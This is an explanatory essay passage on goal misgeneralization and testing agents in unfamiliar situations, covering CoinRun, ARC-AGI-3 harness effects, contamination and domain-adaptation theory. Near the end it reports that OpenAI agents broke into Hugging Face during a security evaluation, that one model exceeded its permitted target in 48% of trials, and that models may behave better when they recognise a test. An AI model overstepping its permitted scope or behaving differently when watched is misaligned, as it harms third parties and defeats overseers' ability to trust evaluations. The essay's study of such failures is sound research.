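*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few varied levels may not be enough to teach the intended goal. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training levels where pursuing the wrong goal lowers the agent's score. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the rest, so its average is at most α below the best possible. Training rarely finds the best policy. If it can stop at any policy whose average is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at one that pursues the wrong goal.

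Suppose α is 1% and ε is 2%. The wrong goal then lowers the agent's average score in training by at most 0.01, so the average is close enough to the best for training to stop. If the agent later meets only levels where the wrong goal lowers its score by more than 0.9, its average will be more than 0.9 below the best. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

Their experiments qualify the encouraging 2% result from CoinRun, because the percentage needed varied between games. In a maze with the cheese usually in the corner, and in a version of keys and chests, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the intended goal from the alternative. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

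They propose choosing the training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is elsewhere. An automatic adversary looks for high-regret levels and gives the agent more of them. They prove that if training brings the agent's worst-case regret close enough to the minimum, it will also do nearly as well as possible under any other mixture of the same levels. (The simple form of the proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level.)

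The strongest version of this method worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. But it used a program that calculated the best possible score for every level, and developers of most real systems have no such program. When the same method had to estimate the best score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. The estimates were misleading because high scores are hard to reach by luck when there are few chests. The method also needs a correct reward in the rare revealing levels. Alice could not have used it for lava, because her written reward had no sensible value for lava.

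### Several hypotheses, or a second opinion

Another approach keeps the original training unchanged and has the agent consider more than one explanation of its reward. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues applied Stuart Armstrong's idea of concept extrapolation to the moved coin. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward. An algorithm called ACE compared the agent's observations there with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at an example of success under each.

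They tested on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places:

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the right candidate | 71.70% |

The first row shows that a raw score can easily mislead. A program that ignores coins does almost as well as an agent that gets the coin in 59% of levels, so that score is little evidence that the agent pursues coins. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for the coin while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. But the ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Unlike the standard agent, it also had 100,000 steps of practice with moved coins, which may explain some of its gain. ACE is proprietary, and the lead author is affiliated with the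 company Aligned AI, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to evaluate the cheese-seeking mouse. They paused training after two-thirds of its 75 million steps and gave GPT-4 some of the mouse's journeys. In 80% of queries, its responses noted that the training levels did not distinguish the cheese from its location. They then recorded the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places, used GPT-4 to choose the better journey in each of 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward model on its choices. GPT-4 chose the second journey slightly too often, so they presented each pair in both orders.

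The mouse finished its training in the original mazes with the new reward. It then did better on randomly placed cheese for seven of the ten sizes of training region, and about as well as before for the other three. There was no gain when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place during training. In those mazes, a mouse that runs to the corner also reaches the cheese, so even a perfect judge would have nothing to correct. Although GPT-4 had identified the ambiguity, the mouse still needed to train in some mazes where the two goals required different behaviour.

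### Predicting the goal from the training

Predicting which of several goals an agent will learn might help us choose how to train it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents learned to find one object, such as a red cross, and others learned to find a second object afterwards. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

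The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, given that training had never required them to choose between two rewarded objects. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the chance of choosing A over B depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

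Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had favoured colour, preferring the yellow gem to the red line. The networks and the objects differed, so neither result is much help in predicting what a new agent will prefer. Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the second stage did not reward them.

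Their model explains this by treating an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises these values until the goal object's total reaches a fixed level, and the values of more noticeable features rise faster. Suppose that shape values rise four times as fast as colour values and that the fixed level is 1. An agent trained on a red cross ends up with 0.8 for "cross" and 0.2 for "red". A black cross is then already worth 0.8, so training on it adds only 0.16 to "cross" and 0.04 to "black". The agent should now prefer a red diamond to a black one, although its latest training rewarded black and not red.

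Brown and Young fitted the full model only to agents trained in one stage, and it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well. The evidence comes from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent.

### Does the agent that runs past the coin malfunction?

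Suppose training gave the CoinRun agent the function of reaching the coin. Then it fails when it runs past the coin, but the failure is a mismatch. If we move the coin back to the end of the level, the agent collects it again. Any explanation of how the agent's policy succeeded in training must mention that the coin was at the end, so having the coin there is one of its Normal conditions.

If the agent's function is to move right, it has not failed. This reading has some support, because moving right helped earn the reward in every training level. The etiological theory can also allow both functions, as it did for the hoverfly chasing unusually fast females. The agent then succeeds at the proximal function and fails at the distal one, and it is still intact.

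If the agent's function comes from its users, whether it fails depends on what they use it for. It fails if someone deploys it to collect coins wherever they are, but "badly designed" describes it better than "broken", because it never had the ability to seek out a moved coin. It works for someone who only wants it to cross levels. On Cummins's theory, the function similarly depends on which capacity is being explained, since moving right contributes to the capacity to cross levels but not to a capacity to find coins anywhere.

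Nanay's theory is the most likely to imply that this is a malfunction. If the agent's users want coins, and there is a fairly close possible world where it turns back for the coin, then turning back is arguably its function, and it is failing to perform it. But the same reasoning implied that an undamaged weight in a spam filter was malfunctioning, which is a reason to distrust the conclusion here.

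Comparing the agent with others trained the same way would not reveal a fault either, because Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from several training runs with different random starting points. Reloading a saved copy would not change the behaviour. Training the agent on levels where the coin has been moved probably would, but if its function was only ever to move right, this would give it a new function rather than restore an old one.

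## How is behaviour in unfamiliar situations tested?

Moving the coin changed one feature of an otherwise familiar game. Researchers also test agents on smaller changes, such as another level built in the same way, and on much larger ones, such as a game with unexplained rules. What they can learn from a failure depends on what they changed.

### From new levels to new rules

The main designs, roughly in order of distance from training, are:

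| Test | What stays the same | What changes | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen levels | The rules, the task and the program that builds the levels | The particular level | The agent learned details of its training levels |
| Values beyond the trained range | The rules and the task | A quantity, such as speed, weight or difficulty | What it learned works only within a range |
| New combinations | Each separate part | Which parts occur together | It learned particular pairings, not the parts |
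| New tasks | The surroundings and how they work | What the agent has to achieve | Its knowledge was tied to the old task, or it misunderstood the new one |
| New environments with unstated rules | Little more than the screen and the controls | The rules, the objects and the goal | It failed to explore, work out the rules, find the goal or plan |

The order is only rough. A very hard unseen level may defeat an agent that copes easily with a simple new task.

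Tests on unseen levels became common in reinforcement learning after 2018. Before then, researchers often trained and tested a game-playing agent on the same few levels, so it could do well by memorising them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game that can generate as many new levels as a tester wants. Agents given enough training levels and enough time learned to play almost perfectly on every level, so an agent that trains on only a few levels and fails on new ones probably saw too little variety in training.

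A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the idea to the 16 games of Procgen. The program varies the layout of each level, the look of the objects, and where and when they appear. In 2020 Procgen was the basis of a competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes the competition as the first, as far as its organisers knew, to focus directly on generalisation across a broad set of generated tasks.

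Scores from these tests can be noisy. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) follows the usual Procgen protocol and averages its final scores over 100 attempts. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured success rate over 100 attempts is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four percentage points, so a difference of two or three points between two agents could easily be luck. In their survey, Kirk and colleagues also criticise benchmarks that rely purely on generated levels, because a new seed changes many things at once and the tester can't choose which.

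Testing beyond the trained range gives more control, though sometimes less than it appears to. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) trained agents on 500 levels of CoinRun, where difficulty ranges from 1 to 3, and tested them on harder ones. These agents learn to reconstruct the scene in front of them, so the experimenters could check what each one had taken in. The harder levels contained new enemies, which the paper's own method included in its reconstructions and rival methods left out. The test therefore changed the content of the levels as well as their difficulty, and some agents made errors before choosing an action.

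A test of new combinations might use a robot that has to handle objects in ten shapes and ten materials. If the robot trains on 95 of the 100 pairs of shape and material and then drops a glass box, one of the five pairs left out, it has probably learned to handle particular objects without learning separately about glass and about boxes. If it trains on only ten pairs, so that every box is cardboard and every bottle is glass, it has no way to learn separately how to handle each shape and how to handle each material. Dropping the glass box is then much less surprising, for the same reason that the CoinRun agent ran past the coin.

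A robot that learned to wash up in a kitchen could be asked to lay the table there, which is a new task in familiar surroundings. If it fails, the tester should check whether it understood the instruction, perhaps by using equally unfamiliar words to ask it to wash up. Similarly, a language-model agent that has booked trains on one website could be asked to cancel a ticket there. Moving the agent to a website with different menus and rules is closer to the case in the last row of the table.

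### The generalisation gap

Write R(π, x) for the score that policy π earns in situation x. With n training situations and m test situations, the generalisation gap is

gap = (1/n) Σ R(π, training situation i) − (1/m) Σ R(π, test situation j)

Suppose agent A scores 10, 9, 9 and 8 on four training levels, and 8, 7, 5 and 4 on four new ones. Its average drops from 9 to 6, a gap of 3. Agent B scores 3, 2, 2 and 1 on both the training levels and the new ones. Its gap is zero, but A's average on the new levels is three times as high. Scores on the new levels are therefore a better basis than the gap for choosing which agent to use on new levels.

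An agent can also have a small gap and high scores but behave terribly. A delivery robot might average 9 in training, then in use score 9 on 99 journeys out of 100 and zero on the other, when it knocks someone down a flight of stairs. Its average in use would be 8.91 and its gap 0.09. If the score counts only parcels delivered on time, even the journey with the accident may score 9. The test may also leave out the change that matters. An agent that had learned only to run right in CoinRun could have almost no gap on new levels where the coin is still at the end.

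A large gap, on the other hand, may come more from the test than from the agent. In *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels for 256 million frames and then played new levels from an unlimited supply. For comparison, the experimenters also trained an agent on an unlimited supply of levels. If an agent trained that way averaged 7 on the four new levels above, only about one of the three missing points would be due to A's limited training, and the other two would be due to harder levels.

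### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how efficiently AI systems learn new skills, released a benchmark made entirely of games with unstated rules. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the controls can include up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. The player is not told what the keys do or how to win. Things on the grid move only as a result of the player's last action.

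Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoid letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so players have to rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things with goals. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes a game called ls20, in which stepping on a switch changes an icon on the far side of the screen and the player has to discover the connection.

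There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing companies' models, and 55 that the foundation keeps for a competition. The foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them. It also considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent needs:

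S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so finishing only the first three levels of a five-level game at the human rate gives (1 + 2 + 3) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 40%. The penalty for extra actions discourages blind search. In a 2025 preview of the benchmark, the two best entries tried as many actions as they could, hoping to win by chance.

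To set the baseline, the foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to play, with no instructions and one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two finished it. The paper reports 486 participants across 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 participants. The baseline for a level was originally the second-best player's number of actions, but it is now the median among players who completed the level, which makes it less sensitive to one lucky run.

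The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. In its published table for the public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%. A model that scores 50% may therefore be doing about as well as an ordinary player.

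At release, none of the four models that the foundation tested reached 1%. Its official scores then rose quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |

ARC Prize reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that it had time to run the model only at "high" reasoning effort, so the model might have scored differently at the maximum setting.

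### Why GPT-6 Astra got two scores

On the day Astra came out, the foundation also published a 99.9% score for it on the same semi-private games. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model each frame, passes its chosen action to the game and determines what the model remembers between turns.

OpenAI investigated this in July with its model Sol, which reasons in private before it replies. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI then reran the 25 public games, letting Sol keep its reasoning and summarise old material that would otherwise have been dropped. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

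ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses that differ in what Astra carries forward. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
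| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps, without private reasoning, it worked things out in its visible notes, which it could keep.

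Both tests used the same Astra weights, but they tested different agents, because a language model's observations include its record of earlier turns and the two harnesses gave Astra different records. The 62.7% therefore measures how well Astra can learn a game while relying on its own notes. It doesn't show that Astra was unable to work out the remaining games, since it solved nearly all of them with a better memory.

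ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by saying that it gives every company's model the same interface, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with it. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize gave a similar answer about fairness in July. That is a good reason to use the harness for ranking models, but a weaker one for treating the result as a measure of how they handle unfamiliar games. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so a harness that discards it also departs from their training conditions. The test then combines the effects of an unfamiliar game and the loss of earlier reasoning. The human players also kept their thoughts between moves, so the Adapter is probably closer to how they played. A widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, used a different harness for each model. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol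 scored 7.8%.

The Adapter result is still impressive. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people, even in games they solved. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

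### Agents built around known games

Two tests from 2026 measured whether agents designed around some games can handle others. The foundation ran one before the release. It hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses while they had access to only three public games, then tested the harnesses on all 25. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its record of past moves. Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of a game called tr87 was 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it, but on another game, bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

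These two figures support a weaker claim than the foundation's conclusion that performance on games a designer has seen does not carry over to unseen ones. Neither game is on its list of the three, so the harness apparently helped with at least one game that its builders had not planned for. The failure on bp35 may also be partly due to the game's difficulty, since only 2 of 14 human attempts finished it, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87.

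Banwait tested an agent called Sarbloh, which combines an openly available language model with an ordinary program that reads the game's grid. The program lists the objects and computes facts about them, such as which areas the player can reach and which shapes are symmetrical. It also guesses what each object is for and suggests an action to test the guess. Banwait tried the program on 23 games that had not been used to design it. The geometric facts were correct every time, but the guesses were right only 6% to 50% of the time, depending on the kind of guess. The facts hold in any game because the program computes them directly from the grid, while the guesses depended heavily on the games it was designed around.

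The whole agent scored 63.5% in one pass through the public games and 16.53% on the hidden competition games. Failure to generalise accounts for at most part of this 47-point gap. The hidden games are harder by design, and Sarbloh may have had less than half as much time per game as in the public run, because the competition allows nine hours on a single graphics processor for all 55 games. Banwait also calculates the public figure without the extra weight for later levels. The hidden-game score was still far above the 1.21% scored by the winner of the competition's first milestone.

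Banwait thinks that most failures in these games are failures of perception, because models receive the grid as thousands of numbers. In one trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished the first level of ls20 in 12 to 24 actions when it had a picture, but took 200 to 300 actions without finishing when it worked from the numbers. The foundation concludes the opposite because the Duke harness solved games from the same numbers. A single trial can't settle the disagreement. Sol's 38.3% also came from text versions of the grids, so a strong model can make substantial progress without a picture.

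### Knowing when to stop

An agent that doesn't know what to do in an unfamiliar situation can still avoid harm if it notices that it doesn't know and stops or asks someone. Testers need to measure both how many mistakes the agent avoids and how often it stops, because an agent could avoid every mistake by always stopping, but it would then do no work.

Suppose an agent faces 1,000 familiar cases, where it errs 2% of the time, and 100 unfamiliar ones, where it errs half the time. If it always acts, it makes 20 + 50 = 70 errors. If it instead stops in 10% of the familiar cases and 80% of the unfamiliar ones, and within each group is no better than chance at stopping where it would have erred, it makes 18 errors in the 900 familiar cases where it acts and 10 in the 20 unfamiliar ones, for a total of 28. But 100 of its 180 stops are in familiar cases. At the same stopping rates, if only one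 case in 1,000 were unfamiliar, more than 99% of stops would be false alarms, and somebody would have to respond to them, as Waymo's remote assistants did in the power cut.

Tests of behaviour in unfamiliar situations should include some that are harmless. Otherwise an agent that avoids everything new will look better than it is. For example, a robot might avoid lava only because it is unfamiliar, and would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason.

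When Sarbloh carries out a plan of several moves, it checks whether the screen changes as it predicted, and halts as soon as it doesn't. This simple check could catch the mirrored camera that Wibowo and colleagues imagined. It detects a problem only after a wrong move, which in a game means one wasted move, so it would not help a robot whose first wrong move took it off the edge of a roof.

An agent in ARC-AGI-3 gets no credit for stopping or asking, and a mistake only uses up actions. Astra's scores are therefore very weak evidence about what it would do in an unfamiliar situation where a mistake could hurt someone.

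OpenAI describes a more relevant test in its announcement of Astra. It designed the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time.

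That result is encouraging, but how strong the evidence is depends on the number and variety of tasks. If a model gets through n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, or about 3% after a hundred tests. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it does in use. Staying within bounds is only part of the desired behaviour, since an agent could do so while trying permitted methods for ever. To find out whether it can tell that a task is impossible, testers would have to check whether it gives up and explains why.

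### Was the case really new?

All these tests depend on the agent not having seen the test cases in training. This is easy to check for a Procgen agent, because the experimenter chose the 200 training levels. A modern language model learns from an enormous collection of text and practice tasks that its developer rarely describes in full, so outsiders usually have to guess whether it has seen a test case.

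A model's reasoning sometimes suggests that a test resembles its training data. The ARC Prize Foundation's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, are puzzles made of coloured grids, and their files store each colour as a number. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only the numbers and never mentioned ARC or its colour scheme, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The foundation infers that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material. This shows that the format was familiar, but not that Gemini had seen the secret test puzzles, and knowing the colours hardly helps to solve them.

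If some test cases have leaked, it is possible to estimate how much they inflate a score. Suppose a model has seen a fraction c of the cases and solves all of those, and solves a fraction p of the rest. Its score is

score = c + (1 − c) · p

If an agent scores 60% on a test, a fifth of the cases had leaked into its training data, and it passed all of those, then its success rate on the remaining cases is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 50%. But this calculation requires knowing what fraction of the cases leaked.

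Test cases can be kept secret and still fall well within the training distribution. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The secret puzzles are then new to the model but similar to ones it trained on, just as new Procgen levels are. The foundation believes this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. If so, a high score on them is weaker evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar problems than the secrecy of the puzzles would suggest.

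This is why the foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 so different from the public ones. It also keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human players' moves. Most outside researchers still have to use the public games, because the private sets are not available for general academic use. *Schema* (2026), for example, tested its agent on the 25 public games.

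The foundation acknowledges a small chance that even the semi-private games could leak, since testing a company's model means sending the games through that company's systems. It also cannot rule out that a developer trained a model on many invented games in the same format. Nothing published shows that OpenAI did this with Astra, but no one could tell from the scores alone.

Testing a model on material released after its training only partly ensures that the situation is unfamiliar. OpenAI mentions that Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. Sol's training data can't have covered that game, but it could have included years of advice about the original Slay the Spire, and a sequel normally keeps many of the old rules.

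## How far does tested behaviour predict untested behaviour?

An agent in use will meet situations that its tests did not include, however new the test situations were. Anyone who relies on the test results assumes that the agent's behaviour in tested situations is a guide to its behaviour in untested ones. Theorists have worked out conditions under which this assumption is safe, and experimenters have measured how often it holds.

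### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a spam filter that learned from the email of existing users and must now work for a new user. They call the existing users' email the source and the new user's email the target. If the filter h misclassifies a fraction ε_S(h) of source emails and ε_T(h) of target emails, then

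ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

An ordinary test on held-back email measures the source error, ε_S(h). The divergence, d, measures how different the two collections are for filters of this kind. Two filters may disagree more often on one collection than on the other, and ½d is the largest gap between those disagreement rates for any pair of filters. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single filter can achieve.

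Suppose our filter gets 4% of source emails wrong and ½d is 10%. Suppose also that the best joint filter gets 1% of source emails and 2% of target emails wrong, so λ is 3%. The two filters can disagree on a source email only if at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 5% of source emails. Their disagreement rate on target emails is at most 10 percentage points higher, or 15%. The joint filter is wrong on 2% of target emails, so ours is wrong on at most 17%, which is 4 + 10 + 3.

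Developers can estimate the divergence without knowing which of the new user's emails are spam. Roughly, they train another classifier to tell source emails from target emails, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. Working from a sample adds another term to the limit. For a filter with three weights, at 95% confidence, this term is about 32 percentage points with 10,000 emails from each collection and about 4 points with a million. The term grows with the number of different ways filters of this kind could label a set of emails. For a large network, the limit can easily exceed 100%, in which case it doesn't rule out any error rate.

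The last term, λ, is harder, because it includes an error rate on the target. Suppose the new user runs a charity raffle. She receives the same mix of emails as everyone else, so the divergence is zero, but a fifth of them are messages that she wants and the existing users would call spam. Any filter must misclassify each of those messages either for her or for the others, so λ is at least 20%, and a filter that was perfect for the existing users will misclassify 20% of her email. The training data could not reveal this, because they contain none of her judgements. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also notes that, in bounds of this general form, even zero divergence may not be enough. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some filter does well in both places, and a developer with no labelled target emails has to accept this without checking it.

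The bound covers binary classifiers, but its terms also help describe the failure of the agent that ran past the moved coin. An agent that looks for coins would do well before and after the move, so the equivalent of λ is small. But the equivalent of the divergence is large, because moving the coin made agents that look for coins behave differently from agents that run right.

### What an agent must know to adapt

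Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well after many different shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, meaning a description of which things affect which others and how strongly. Their result applies when the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible average score, stays below some limit after every shift in a large set. Someone who knew the agent's choices under all those shifts could then reconstruct the causal model. The reconstruction is exact if the regret is zero. If the regret is small, the errors in the model grow in proportion to it, and some weak causal links may be missing.

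One example is a doctor who assesses patients' risk and moves to a ward where everyone has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment on the ward by making random decisions, so to do well from the start she must already know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The proof uses the points at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose a doctor must label a whole ward "infected" or "not infected", and the right label is whichever fits more than half of the patients. Normally a share p of them are infected. Then an accident infects a randomly chosen share q of all the patients, and she learns q. The total share infected is now q + (1 − q)p. If she always chooses correctly, and switches to "infected" when q reaches 37.5%, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 20%. Her choices alone show that she knew the normal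 rate of infection. Richens and Everitt show that similar tests on other variables recover the causal links between them.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. This suits diagnosis but not driving, where steering changes what happens next.
- At least one possible shift changes which decision is best.
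- The agent copes with every "local" shift, which is any change to a variable that does not depend on the values of the others, and with random mixtures of such shifts.
- The environment is not one of the rare, finely balanced ones in which some variable affects the outcome but never the average score.

The agent also knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the result also applies to agents that have to work out the shift for themselves. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop the first assumption. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem for agents that pursue goals over several steps: any such agent that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment.

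These theorems are of limited use for predicting untested behaviour. An agent that copes with ten tested shifts may not cope with others, and it may have got through those ten without a full causal model. The training data may also be insufficient to learn one. The parcel robot's data, for example, fit both the theory that red labels make parcels due for shipping and the theory that workers put red labels on parcels that are already due. Richens and Everitt also point out that an agent can use a good causal model to pursue any objective in the same environment. The model makes the agent likely to be competent after a shift, but we can infer little from it about what the agent will be trying to do.

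### Accuracy on the line

Experiments have found more regularity than the theory suggests. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and compared each model's accuracy on familiar images with its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. For many kinds of shift, the results lay close to a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

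| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A new collection made in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on other images | Photographs from cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

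The lines are straighter if accuracies are rescaled with the probit, which turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose that for some shift the rescaled accuracy on unfamiliar images is 0.7 times the rescaled accuracy on familiar ones. A model that scores 84.1% on familiar images then scores about 75.8% on unfamiliar ones, and a model that scores 97.7% drops to about 91.9%. Both do worse after the shift, but we could have predicted by how much. Bounds like those of Ben-David and colleagues can predict the new accuracy closely only if it is close to the old one.

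Increasing model size, training time or the amount of data from the same source moved models along the line without changing it. Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no clear line. In one task, models looked for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Adding ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs also gave a weak relation, with an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs.

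The line can predict how a new model will do in a new situation only after someone has tested several other models on labelled images from that situation. There is no line yet for a hospital that opens tomorrow, and a developer can't know beforehand whether results on its images will resemble those on next year's satellite pictures or those on the tumour images.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

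Models with the same score on familiar data can also behave very differently on unfamiliar data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which of these models a developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training.

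They repeated the same training with different random numbers, then gave the resulting models "stress tests" of particular aspects of behaviour. In one experiment, they trained ten models to detect a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models differed more from one another on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera provided only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference. Two of the models gave almost equally reliable probabilities of disease for each of the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one.

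They also trained a hundred models based on BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. The stress test measured how strongly a model's choices correlated with the actual proportion of women in each profession. A model that tended to link "she" with the nurse and "he" with the mechanic would show a high correlation. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy, so a developer could hardly have used accuracy to pick a model that relied less on stereotypes.

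D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data. For example, doctors sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions they believe to be cancerous, so a classifier trained on photographs of lesions becomes more accurate by detecting the ink. Retraining such a classifier should produce the same fault each time. Faults caused by underspecification vary between training runs, so developers can look for them by training several models and checking where they disagree.

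This check can miss cases, though. The original coin levels left the agent's goal open, yet agents from several training runs all ran to the right. When retrained models disagree, the training data probably left something open. But the data may have done so even when the models agree, because the training method may favour the same answer every time.

### Evidence from language models

For language models, researchers in 2025 and 2026 have found both large and small falls in performance, depending on the task and the distribution shift. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports some of the largest, from testing two models on purpose-built tasks. Both models got every familiar case right. On new compositions of the tasks, LLaMA3-8B got 8.52% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%, and both got nothing right on cases further from their training. The paper concludes that such models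 learn narrow templates for reasoning. The models were fairly small and the tasks artificial, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026, but it does show that a model can get every familiar case right and still fail completely on related ones.

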